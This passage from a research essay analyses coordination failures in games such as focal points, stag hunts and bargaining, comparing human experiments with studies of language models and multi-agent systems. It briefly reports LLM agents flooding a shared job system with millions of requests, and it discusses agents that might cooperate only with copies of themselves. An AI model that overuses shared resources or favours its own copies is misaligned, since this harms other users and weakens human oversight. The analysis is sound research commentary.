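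The behavioural definition is also so broad that a thermostat counts as intending to warm the room, since it switches off when something else heats the room. The definition is therefore a poor basis for moral blame, but it is enough for choosing a remedy, because it identifies what would make the harmful behaviour stop.

### Inferring cooperation or competition from actions

In *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016) built a model that infers whether another player is cooperating or competing. They tested it on people who moved coloured circles around a grid. Players lost a point for each attempted move. A player who reached a goal of their own colour earned ten points and ended the round, so both players could score only by arriving on the same turn.

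The model has two ways of planning. In cooperative mode, a player works out what a single controller of both circles would do to maximise a weighted sum of their payoffs, and then plays their own part. In competitive mode, a player maximises their own payoff and assumes that the other will head for a goal without taking anyone else into account. After each round, the model compares how likely the observed moves were under each mode and updates its estimate by Bayes' rule:

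P(mode | moves) ∝ P(moves | mode) × P(mode).

How much a joint success reveals about the players' intentions depends on the game. Suppose the players are equally likely to be cooperative or competitive, and cooperative players both reach their goals in 90% of rounds. In a coordination game, competitive players might also both succeed in 60% of rounds, so one joint success raises the probability that the players are cooperative only to 60%. In a social dilemma, where each player can gain by competing, competitive players might both succeed in just 10% of rounds, so one joint success raises that probability to 90%.

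About 50 pairs of people played each of four games for 30 rounds. Across pairs, the model's predicted rates of joint success correlated with the actual rates at 0.96 or 0.97 in every game. Versions with only one mode had correlations of 0.60 to 0.91 in the two coordination games and −0.09 to 0.45 in the two social dilemmas. Including both modes clearly improved the predictions, but the model used each pair's earlier rounds to predict the next, so some of its accuracy may come from people repeating their earlier behavior.

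Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid much of the identification problem by assuming that all players know what the others want and plan fairly well. They also leave out other aims, such as punishing or teaching. "Competitive" here means self-interested, so the model has no category for players who would give up some of their own reward to make the other lose. It would have to classify such players, or those who had misunderstood the rules, as either cooperative or competitive.

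## Incompatible conventions and focal points

Two people who want to match their choices may be unable to decide from the payoffs alone. In the corridor game, left and right are equally good, so each player needs some other reason to expect a particular choice from the other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often rely on whatever stands out. A *focal point* is an option that stands out to all players, so that each expects the others to choose it. When Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York City without having made plans, many chose Grand Central Station at noon. A focal point need not be better than the alternatives. For example, two people who win a prize if they name the same side of a coin tend to choose heads, although tails would work equally well.

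The philosopher David Lewis built on this idea in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, a regular way of acting is a convention if nearly everyone in a group follows it, everyone expects the others to, and each person prefers to follow it as long as the others do. Some other rule must have been possible, as with driving on the left, where drivers would be just as happy on the right if everyone else drove there. Once a rule has worked, the precedent makes it stand out the next time.

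Two groups can settle on different conventions, and their members may then fail to cooperate when they meet. Each may be competent and well-meaning, and may follow a rule that has never failed within their own group. Unlike stubborn or hostile parties, they have a conditional preference for their rule, and either would switch if they knew that the other was going to act differently.

### Measuring how well people match

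In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) turned Schelling's informal questions into a controlled experiment. Some people just answered each question, while others tried to give the same answer as a partner they couldn't talk to. If answers match more often in the second group, its members must be relying on more than their own tastes.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) adapted this design for 301 people in the United States in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked twelve open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Two people gave the same answer 14% of the time when they only had to pick an answer, and 31% of the time when matching could earn them a bonus.

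The usual measure is the *coordination index*, which is the chance that two players drawn at random from a group made the same choice. If n people answer, and m_j of them choose option j, then

CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose ten people choose among five evenings for a party. Six choose Saturday, two Friday, one Sunday and one Monday. The index is (6 × 5 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) = 32/90, or about 0.36. Multiplying by the number of options gives the *normalised* index, here 1.78. Random choice would give about 1, and perfect agreement would give 5.

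Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, used three instructions with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. "Pick" asked them to choose an option, "guess" to guess what a partner would choose, and "coordinate" to choose the same option as a partner. There were 14 questions in each city. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, give the average normalised indices:

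| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam** | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| **Nottingham** | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

When people picked an option without trying to coordinate, they agreed only slightly more often than chance. They agreed much more often when they tried to coordinate, so most of their success came from thinking about each other.

### Level-k and team reasoning

Economists disagree about what that thinking consists of. In *level-k* reasoning, a level-0 player picks whatever appeals to them. A level-1 player expects a level-0 partner, so they pick what appeals to most people. A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner, and so on. *Cognitive hierarchy theory* is similar, but each player expects a mixture of partners from all the lower levels.

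In *team reasoning*, players ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" They look for a rule that would succeed if both followed it, such as choosing the odd one out. This can lead them to an option that neither likes.

The "guess" instruction helps separate the two theories. A level-k player who wants to coordinate reasons much like someone guessing what a partner would pick, so both should favour the same option, while a team reasoner may choose something else. One Nottingham question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Most people chose Florida both when guessing and when coordinating, as level-k reasoning would predict if Florida has the most obvious appeal. In Amsterdam, the index rose much further for coordinating than for guessing, which fits team reasoning better. Bardsley and colleagues found strong support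 for team reasoning in one of their two experiments and support for cognitive hierarchy theory in the other.

People seem able to use either method, and this itself causes miscoordination. If one player goes to Florida because it is popular and the other goes to Ontario because it is the odd one out, they fail to meet even though both reasoned sensibly.

### How small payoff differences weaken a focal point

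Schelling thought that focal points could also settle cases where the players' interests differ, since both sides need to agree on something. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested how far this holds in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. They asked players to imagine choosing between Chicago's Sears Tower and the less famous AT&T Building across the street (instructions in the paper's *Web Appendix*). In the equal version, each player would receive $100 if they matched at either building. In the unequal version, a match would give one player $110 and the other $100, and the building determined who got more. Players also played a similar game for real money, with options labelled X and Y. A match paid each player $5 in the equal version, and $5 to one and $6 to the other in the unequal version.

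Players coordinated often when the payoffs were equal. With even a tiny difference, the labels lost much of their force and mismatches were common.

As in the Battle of the Sexes, such a small difference in payoffs barely changes how often players mismatch if they ignore the labels and randomise in equilibrium. They would mismatch about 50.4% of the time with $5 and $6, against 50% with equal payoffs. The drop in coordination therefore comes mainly from losing the focal point, because neither player can be sure whether the other will follow the label or the money.

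Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich suggest level-k reasoning as an explanation for the mismatches. Suppose players start by assuming that the other will go for the extra dollar. A level-1 player then gives way, so two level-1 players miss each other because each goes to the other's favourite. A level-2 player expects the other to give way and goes for their own favourite, so two level-2 players also miss each other. They meet only if one is at level 1 and the other at level 2. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) reports that models of this kind often predict people's first attempt at a game better than equilibrium does.

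Holding out for a larger payoff does not necessarily mean a player is greedy. When two players both insist on an extra dollar, each may have expected the other to yield, and each might have yielded if they had reasoned one step less.

### What stands out to a language model

Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models. Their main results cover seven older open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. They asked each question 90 times and varied the order of the options.

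Overall, the models matched each other well. They did better than people on the "pick" task, where people follow their own tastes and models tend to give the same few answers. When asked to coordinate, the models were still competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

The worst failures involved choices that are obvious to people for social or cultural reasons. When choosing among five times of the week, people overwhelmingly coordinated on Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Another question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People chose money, and two of them would match about 87% of the time (a normalised index of 4.33). The models most often chose chocolate and would match about 54% of the time (2.71). They did slightly better (2.80) when nobody had asked them to coordinate.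 Given a list of years, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number, while people preferred 2000.

The models had some of this knowledge but did not use it. When the researchers told them that they were from Nottingham and had a human partner from there, their average index rose to match or exceed the human one. On the question about times of the week, they now chose Saturday night almost every time. This is good evidence that they had failed earlier because of a mismatch in what stood out, not because they couldn't follow the task. But the instruction did not help with the choice between Florida and the other places.

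Telling the models to choose the option most unlike the rest did help there. They mostly chose Ontario, and their coordination index was 2.86, almost the same as the 2.88 that people had reached by choosing Florida. Yet a person paired with a model would usually have failed to coordinate, so a high index within a group doesn't show that its members will coordinate well with outsiders.

Aharon and colleagues also combined answers from people and GPT-oss-120B into one group. On the Nottingham coordination questions, the mixed group's normalised index was 0.87 lower than that of people alone. The cultural instruction reduced this difference to 0.49.

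More reasoning did not make the models better at matching, and sometimes made them worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote long arguments and then chose the first option on the list, which could differ between partners because the researchers had shuffled the options. With the cultural instruction and the highest reasoning setting, the model often picked 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league. This is a clever choice of something that matters in Nottingham, but a poor guess at what most people there would choose. A player who reasons further than their partner can fail to match them.

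### Greed or mismatch at the Bargaining Table

A failure to match is harder to diagnose when the players also compete. In the Bargaining Table game, two players each have a home square on a 9 × 9 board that holds several disks of different values. Without talking, each decides which player should get each disk. If they agree about a disk, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

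A disk may be contested because both players claimed it or because each gave it to the other. Even when both claimed it, they may have been following different conventions rather than acting out of greed. One player might think that disks belong to whoever is nearer, and the other that both players should end up with similar totals.

Aharon and colleagues do not separate greed from mismatch, but their figures allow a rough estimate. They used choices that university students had made in an earlier experiment on ten boards. Two players who claim everything lose 20.8 points each, so all the disks together are worth 20.8 / 0.2 = 104 points. If two players contest disks worth x, their joint payoff is

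(104 − x) − 0.4x = 104 − 1.4x.

Pairs of students earned 51.5 points between them, so they contested disks worth about 37.5 points, or 36% of the total.

The students' losses against a program that claims every disk show how much they claimed, because a student loses 20% of the value of the disks they claim. Students lost 10.6 points in one role and 11.1 in the other, so they claimed disks worth about 53 and 55 points. Together these claims exceed the 104 points available by only about 5. If the students had agreed about which disks were whose, they would have contested very little. Instead, disks worth about 21 points were claimed by both students, and disks worth about 16 by neither.

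On average, the students' demands nearly fitted together, and most of their losses came from mismatched choices of which disks to claim. But the average could look the same if some students claimed nearly everything and others nearly nothing. Pairs of greedy students would then produce the doubly claimed disks, and pairs of generous students the unclaimed ones. We would need each student's choices to rule this out, as with the concertgoers who always insist or always give way.

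When a language model took one student's place, the joint payoff rose to 60.8 points, so the value of the contested disks fell to about 31 points. GPT-oss-120B played much like a program that gives each disk to the nearer player. A larger model did better than a smaller one, but more reasoning again did not help.

### Why copies match well and spread out badly

Copies of one model have an advantage in matching games, because whatever stands out to one copy is likely to stand out to the other. This similarity hurts them when they need to choose different things, such as different files to edit or different times to use a machine.

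Ballestero and colleagues formalize this using a, the probability that two agents give the same answer. The agents' expected payoff is a if they get 1 point for matching and 0 otherwise, and 1 − a if they get the point for differing. Two copies that always give the same answer to the same question have a = 1, so they always score when the aim is to match and never score when the aim is to differ. An agent that picks at random from n options guarantees an expected payoff of (n − 1)/n when the aim is to differ, but only 1/n when the aim is to match.

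Sixteen models answered the same twelve open questions that were given to people, and an added third task required partners to give different answers. The figures show how often two players gave the same answer.

| | Just pick | Try to match | Try to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| **Two copies of one model** | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| **Two different models** | 36% | 52% | 8% |

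The models changed their answers to suit the task rather than simply repeating their habits. When asked for any positive number, they chose 1 only 5.8% of the time, but this rose to 78.8% when they had to match. When they had to differ, their written reasoning usually discussed obscure answers, which is a sensible approach, but both copies tend to produce the same obscure answer.

Part of the problem is a capability failure, since language models are poor at choosing randomly. Ballestero and colleagues asked 14 of the models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Copies of the same model then agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% when they were just trying to differ. The models could therefore do better than they did unprompted, though still not as well as people. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy reduced agreement by only about 2 percentage points.

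Agents doing practical work have the same problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all based on one model, that started building a game together at the same moment. Each could name its own branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 chose the same name. Even if the other 12 names were all different, the coordination index would be (18 × 17) / (30 × 29), or 0.35. That would be a good score if the agents had been trying to match, but here the matching names made them interfere with each other's work.

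Anthropic also had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times per second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. This could look like a deliberate attack to the system's owner.

The branch names are a clear case of miscoordination, because no agent gained anything by using another's name. The job queue is less clear, because each agent had a reason to ask more often to get its own jobs through, whatever the others did. The flood of requests may therefore partly reflect competition for a scarce resource. Giving each agent its own time slot would help distinguish miscoordination from competition. Agents that only lacked a way to take turns should keep to their slots, while agents that put their own jobs first may still try to use others' slots.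 Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on protocols, but expects its success to depend on the agents' motives and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

### Self-play and cross-play

If clashing conventions cause a failure, agents should do well with partners who share their convention and badly with those who don't. Researchers test this by comparing *self-play*, in which agents work with the partners they trained with, to *cross-play*, in which they work with partners trained separately. With language models, they usually compare pairs of the same model to pairs of different models instead.

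Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) developed this comparison in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, where "zero-shot" means that the partners have never met. In one of their examples, two players choose among ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. Another pair will probably settle on a different lever, so if we take one agent from each pair, they match with probability 1/9. Their expected score falls from 1 to about 0.11, even though every agent is as skilled as before and has the same goal as its partner.

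*Other-play* is a training method that prevents such arbitrary habits. It shuffles the labels of interchangeable options between partners, so an agent can't rely on its partner sharing its name for a particular lever. Formally, it looks for the strategy π that maximises

E_φ[J(π, φ(π))],

where J is the pair's score and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Under this rule, choosing one of the nine equal levers scores 1/9 on average, while choosing the unique lever scores 0.9. The agent gives up a tenth of a point and gains a partner it can count on. A team reasoner would make the same choice.

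Experiments with language models show a similar gap. In Ballestero and colleagues' matching task, copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time and different models 52%. The gap was already 22 percentage points when the models were just picking an option, without trying to match, so it seems to come from shared habits rather than any special skill at anticipating a copy. The driving experiment that Hammond reports, in which models with US and Indian rules blocked an ambulance, included cross-play but not self-play.

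*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tests only self-play. Copies of a language model steered two to six robots around a grid. When several robots sought the same goal, each separately named the robot that should have it. They shared one payoff based on how long the slowest robot would take, so this was a common-interest game.

In one example, the first robot is 3 steps from the contested goal and 5 from the alternative, while the second is 4 and 8 steps away. The team needs 8 steps if the first robot takes the contested goal, but only 5 if the second does. Both robots should therefore name the second robot to take it, even though the first is nearer.

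Across 8,511 such disputes, first-time agreement ranged from 60.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 99.0% for Gemma 4 12B, and five of the seven models agreed more than 90% of the time. Most disputes involved two robots, which would agree half the time by tossing coins, so the lowest figure is not far above chance. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B share whatever conventions the model has, so a clash of conventions is a poor explanation for its failures. The model was more likely bad at working out the best assignment or at applying any rule consistently. We can't tell from this experiment how well Gemma would do with a different partner. Because the distances point to a best answer, two different models that both calculate well might agree without sharing any convention.

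Several causes predict different results in the two conditions, at least for tasks in which agents need to match:

| Cause | With a copy or training partner | With a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible conventions | Succeeds | Fails |
| Capability failure | Fails | Usually fails |
| Hostility towards any partner | Fails | Fails |
| Different standards of fairness | Succeeds | Fails |

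A low cross-play score should be compared with both partners' self-play scores. If one agent succeeds 99% of the time with its copy, another succeeds 60% with its own, and the two succeed 75% together, the weaker partner's lack of skill could explain the result. If they succeed only 20% of the time together, something about the combination must be causing failures. In tasks where agents need to differ, cross-play scores are higher than self-play scores. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies succeeded at giving different answers 73% of the time, while pairs of different models succeeded 92% of the time.

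Even a large gap in a matching task doesn't prove that the agents miscoordinated. An agent that recognises its own copies and helps only them would produce the same gap on purpose. Two agents with different standards of fairness, like those that Stastny and colleagues trained, would too, since each cooperates well with a partner that divides things the same way.

Telling one agent in advance what its partner will do can help separate these cases. In the lever example, an agent that knows which lever its partner will pull can pull the same one without giving anything up, so the failure should disappear. But an agent with its own standard of fairness may have to accept a smaller share to match its partner, and may refuse even though it knows exactly what its partner will do.

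## Choosing the safe option for fear of the other player

Two players can agree on which outcome is best and still miss it because each doubts that the other will do their part. Affonso's standard stag hunt pays 4 for joint stag, 0 for stag alone, 3 for hares against a stag hunter and 2 for joint hares. If a player expects the other to hunt the stag with probability p, the stag is at least as good a choice when

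4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p),

or p ≥ 2/3. Affonso also used a "risky" version with payoffs of 5, 0, 4 and 3, which raises the threshold to 3/4. A hunter who is 70% sure of the other should hunt the stag in the standard game and hares in the risky one. In both games the hunter wants exactly what the other wants, which is for both to hunt the stag.

Joint stag is the *payoff-dominant* equilibrium because both players get more there than at joint hare. Joint hare is the *risk-dominant* equilibrium because hunting hare is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), an experiment with human players, measures risk dominance by the share of possible beliefs about the other player that favour hunting stag. That share is one third in Affonso's standard game and one quarter in the risky one. Joint stag becomes risk-dominant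 when the share exceeds one half.

### Fear and greed

A player can have two reasons to defect. Greed is what they gain by defecting on a partner who cooperates. Fear is the loss they avoid by defecting when the partner defects too. Using the payoffs given earlier, with positive numbers favouring defection:

| Game | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| **Chicken** | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
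| **Standard stag hunt** | 3 − 4 = −1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| **Risky stag hunt** | 4 − 5 = −1 | 3 − 0 = 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, greed and fear are both reasons to defect, so a player who defects could be acting on either. In chicken, only greed is a reason to go straight, and in the stag hunt, only fear is a reason to hunt hares.

This holds for players who care only about their own payoffs. A player who wants to beat the other may hunt hares for a different reason, which is that a hare hunter never earns less than the other player. Suppose such a player subtracts a fraction s of the other's payoff from their own. If the other is certain to hunt the stag, joining in is worth 4 − 4s and hunting hares is worth 3, so the player prefers hares when s is above 1/4. Convincing a player that the other will hunt the stag therefore distinguishes the two motives, because a fearful player will switch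 to the stag and one with s above 1/4 will keep hunting hares.

### How people play

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross ran some of the first experiments on this problem. In *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games* (1990), people played games with two equilibria, one of which was better for both players. They tended to reach an equilibrium, but not always the better one. Which one they settled on could depend on the payoffs of a third option that no player had a good reason to choose.

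The same researchers used a simpler game in *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992). The safe option gave a player 800 points whatever the other player did. The risky option gave 1,000 points if both chose it and 0 otherwise, so it was worth choosing only if a player was at least 80% sure the other would choose it too. Without messages, both players chose the safe option in 160 of 165 plays, and they never both chose the risky one. The points determined a player's chance of winning a fixed prize, so an ordinary dislike of gambling is a poor explanation for choosing the safe option.

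The problem is harder in large groups. In a *minimum-effort game*, everyone's payoff depends on whoever does least, as on a production line that moves at the speed of its slowest worker. The best-known results come from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), in which each member of a group of 14 to 16 people chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each person received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each would earn $1.30 if everyone chose 7, but only $0.70 if everyone chose 1. In the first round, 31% chose 7 and 2% chose 1. By the tenth, 72% chose 1.

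Raising your effort by one level costs 10 cents and earns 20 cents if everyone else has gone at least that high, so it is worth doing only if you think the chance of that is more than 50%. In a group of 16 whose members choose independently, you would need to be about 95% sure of each of the other 15 (0.5^(1/15) ≈ 0.955). With one partner, you would only need to be more than 50% sure. When people played in fixed pairs, 12 of the 14 pairs reached level 7.

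The experimenters also ran rounds in which effort was free, so nobody could lose by choosing a high level. Most people in the large groups then chose 7. A spiteful player could still have lowered everyone's payoff by choosing 1, so the earlier collapse had little to do with spite. People had also understood that high effort was better for the group.

Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to *strategic uncertainty*, or doubt about what others will do. Results from Goeree and Holt fit this explanation. When they raised the cost of effort without changing which outcomes were equilibria, people chose lower efforts. A theory based only on the set of equilibria predicts no change, but a higher cost means that a player must be more confident that the others will choose high effort before it is worth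 doing the same.

### From hares to first strikes

Fear can also lead people to attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who is also armed. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder may expect this and shoot even sooner. Schelling called this the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack*.

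Baliga and Sjöström showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) how a small doubt can grow into a certain arms race. Two states each decide whether to buy weapons, and neither knows how costly the other finds this. For illustration, suppose a state gains 1 if it alone is armed and loses 10 if it alone is unarmed. The cost c of arming is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 9. If a state expects its rival to arm with probability q, it will arm when

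(1 − q) − c > −10q, or c < 1 + 9q.

A state with a cost below 1 arms whatever it expects its rival to do. The rival has a one in nine chance of being such a state, so the probability q that it arms is at least 1/9, which is enough to make any state with a cost below 2 arm as well. This raises q to at least 2/9, so states with costs below 3 also arm. The same step repeats until every state arms, whatever its cost. Yet eight times out of nine, a state would have stayed unarmed if it had been sure that its rival would too.

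Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model requires a strong suspicion that the other side is aggressive. Here a weak suspicion is enough, because each step leads states that were slightly less willing to arm to do so too. If costs were instead spread evenly from 0 to 18, the process would stop at a cost of 2, and a state would arm only one time in nine.

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, tested in the laboratory whether people attack out of fear of being attacked. Two people each had some money and a button. Pressing the button cost a little money, destroyed much more of the other person's money and disabled their button. The only benefit of attacking was protection from the other person's attack. Nearly half of the participants attacked when both people had a button, but only one of 26 did when the other person had none.

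Spite predicts the opposite, if anything, since a defenceless victim is easier to hurt. Some people may have felt worse about attacking somebody harmless, so the comparison could hide a little spite, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports the same pattern among 176 participants divided into arbitrary groups. Fear increased attacks but spite did not, and people were no more likely to attack outsiders than members of their own group.

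In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic describes staying passive as the choice that earns more, which is true if the other person is also passive. But if an attack costs k and being attacked costs L, attacking first is worthwhile when the chance that the other person is about to attack exceeds k/L. Nearly half of all participants attacked, and k was much smaller than L, so the attackers' fear of being attacked was realistic. Their attacks were still deliberate, but the way to prevent them was to remove the threat.

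### How language models play

Affonso's models played both the standard and the risky stag hunt without messages. But the published coordination score combines these with other games and counts two hare hunters as a successful match, so players who all hunt hare out of fear of each other could still score high.

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, report stag hunts separately. They used GPT-5.1 to turn AI risks into 1,535 short stories with the structure of different games, including 317 stag hunts. Fifteen models played against copies of themselves without messages. On average, they made the choice that was best for both in 57% of stag hunts and 47% of prisoner's dilemmas. The averages hide very different patterns:

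| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 85% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 20% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 31% |
| **Claude 4.5 Opus** | 98% | 70% |

Gemini 3 Flash played as if it were self-interested but not afraid of the other player. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, which used games without a story. Eight of their nine models defected essentially every time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but models chose stag at high rates in the stag hunt. Both choices make sense for a player who wants the highest payoff and expects the other player to see that stag is better for both.

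GPT-5.2's results are harder to explain. It was one of five models out of 15, along with Claude 4.5 Opus, that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. A model that chooses the safe option in a stag hunt out of fear should also defect in the prisoner's dilemma, where fear and greed are both reasons to defect. The stories used to present the games may explain this. In one prisoner's dilemma, cooperating meant accepting limits on autonomous weapons, which a model might choose because it sounds responsible. In a stag hunt, the safe option might sound sensible. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models defected about 91% of the time on average.

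Models' choices in group games don't follow the thresholds either. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, play a stag hunt. Hunting stag paid 20 if all ten joined in and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare paid 12 regardless, so stag was the better choice only for a player about 94% sure that each of the other nine would join. The copies still settled on stag in nearly every condition. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models chose efficient effort levels in minimum-effort games more consistently than people.

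But *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which groups of four models never succeeded in hunting the stag without messages. The stag paid 10 and hares paid 3, so a player who was 67% sure that each of the other three would hunt the stag had enough reason to join them. If careful calculation of risk explained both results, the group of ten should have found the stag harder to hunt than the groups of four did. The group result also reveals little about any one player's choice, since a single hare hunter is enough to spoil the hunt.

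A version of the stag hunt with messages gives better evidence of fear. El Mir and colleagues found that models mostly abandoned the stag when told that some messages were hidden from them, but kept hunting it when the same messages were missing and they hadn't been told.

A model can also choose hare without fearing its partner. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested four small models in repeated games. Without messages, the models switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time, whereas a player choosing at random with fixed odds would switch at most half the time. Some kept switching even in a game where one action was better whatever the partner did. In 591 of 600 pairs of Qwen 2.5 7B agents, both agents switched after every round of that game. When a model switches like this, a single choice of hare is not evidence of fear.

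Instructions also affect whether agents cooperate. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), Mistral Large almost always cooperated when both players' instructions gave them a cooperative personality, and almost never when both were given a selfish one. This held in every game, including the stag hunt, where even a selfish player would hunt the stag if it trusted the other to do the same.

Hunting the stag does not prove trust either. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested models in a game where a group may lose its money if its members contribute too little to a common fund. Most models contributed their fair share even when there was no risk of losing the money. A model with this habit might hunt the stag regardless of what its partner is likely to do.

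In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tried to connect choices to expectations. Models took turns choosing in repeated stag hunts, and a program secretly reversed some players' choices before the others saw them. The remaining players hunted the stag less often as the number of reversals rose. Three simple rules each used publicly visible information to estimate the chance of others hunting the stag, then compared it with a threshold. The rules matched the models' choices about equally well, but Liu and colleagues warn that this does not show that the models held such beliefs or calculated anything like a threshold.

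A more direct test would be to tell a model how likely its partner is to hunt the stag, and to vary that probability. A model that hunts hares only out of fear should switch to the stag when the probability reaches about 67% in Affonso's standard game and 75% in the risky one. A sufficiently competitive model would hunt hares even at 100%, and one that cooperates out of habit would hunt the stag even at 10%.

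## Incompatible demands in bargaining

Players in a stag hunt fail to cooperate because they doubt each other, whereas bargainers can fail because each is too confident that the other will settle for less. The simplest example is the *Nash demand game*, which John Nash introduced in the 1950s. Two players each claim a share of 100 points without seeing the other's claim. They get what they claimed if the claims add up to 100 or less, and otherwise both get nothing.

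Any two claims that add up to exactly 100 form an equilibrium. A player who raises their claim pushes the total over 100 and gets nothing, and a player who lowers it gets less. This holds for a split of 99 and 1 as well as for 50 and 50, and all these splits are on the Pareto frontier. There is also an equilibrium in which both players claim 100 and get nothing, since neither can get anything by changing only their own claim.

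A player's best claim therefore depends on what they expect the other to claim. If Ann expects Ben to claim 40, her best claim is 60. If Ben expects Ann to claim 40, his best claim is also 60. Together they claim 120 and get nothing. This is miscoordination, because each would have claimed 40 if they had been sure the other would claim 60.

Suppose Ann thinks that Ben will claim either 40 or 50 points. If she claims 50, she is certain to get it, but if she claims 60, she gets it only if Ben claims 40. She should claim 60 only if she thinks the chance of that is above 5/6. An equally selfish but less confident player would claim 50, so a high claim is weak evidence of unusual greed.

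Language models don't seem to demand too much in this game. In matches between different models, Affonso found average demands of 32% to 51% of the total, with Anthropic's models at the low end. Two players who each demand 41% leave 18% unclaimed, so at these averages the main loss would come from demanding too little. However, some pairs may still have demanded more than the total between them, which the averages wouldn't show.

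### Two fair answers to the same game

An equal split is an obvious focal point when the players are in the same position. It is less obvious when they aren't. Stastny and colleagues used an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A *utilitarian* standard ranks outcomes by their total points, so Bach is best (5 points against 4). An *egalitarian* standard ranks them by the points of whoever gets least, so Stravinsky is best (2 points against 1). Nash proposed a third standard, which maximises the product of the players' gains, so the players should choose the concert by tossing a coin that both can see. They then expect 3 and 1.5 points, a product of 4.5, while either concert alone gives a product of 4.

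All three standards are impartial, which means their recommendations wouldn't change if the players swapped places. Two parties who follow different defensible standards have a *normative disagreement*. If one player here is a utilitarian and the other an egalitarian, they go to different concerts and get nothing, even if both are trying to be fair.

Some demands can't be justified by any impartial standard. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two equilibria, one worth 15 and 10 points to the players and the other worth 1 and 11. No impartial standard favours the second equilibrium, so a player who holds out for 11 points can't appeal to fairness. In the ordinary, symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, every impartial standard allows a coin toss, so fair-minded players have no reason to disagree.

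Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four games and tested them with their training partners and with partners trained separately. In the prisoner's dilemma and a simple coin-collecting game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate, agents usually kept cooperating with new partners. In the asymmetric concert game and a harder coin game, cooperation fell slightly when the new partners had the same standard of fairness, and sharply when they had different ones. The researchers scored each result by whichever standard gave it the highest score, so the fall does not come from judging one agent by another's idea of fairness. The same learning methods had succeeded in the prisoner's dilemma, so general hostility or incompetence is a poor explanation.

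Some of the agents used a form of tit-for-tat, the cooperate-then-punish approach described earlier. In the concert game, they didn't treat a partner's different choice as defection, but they had no other way to respond to it, so they kept making different choices. In the harder coin game, the players' combined payoff was highest if they always moved onto a shared coin together, but one player gained more from this than the other. An egalitarian standard lets the player who gains less sometimes take a coin of its own colour. The tit-for-tat agents mistook some of these moves for defection and punished them.

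Stastny and colleagues call the agents that avoid this mistake *norm-adaptive*. They work as follows:

1. The agent starts with a list of standards that it accepts, and chooses one to play by.
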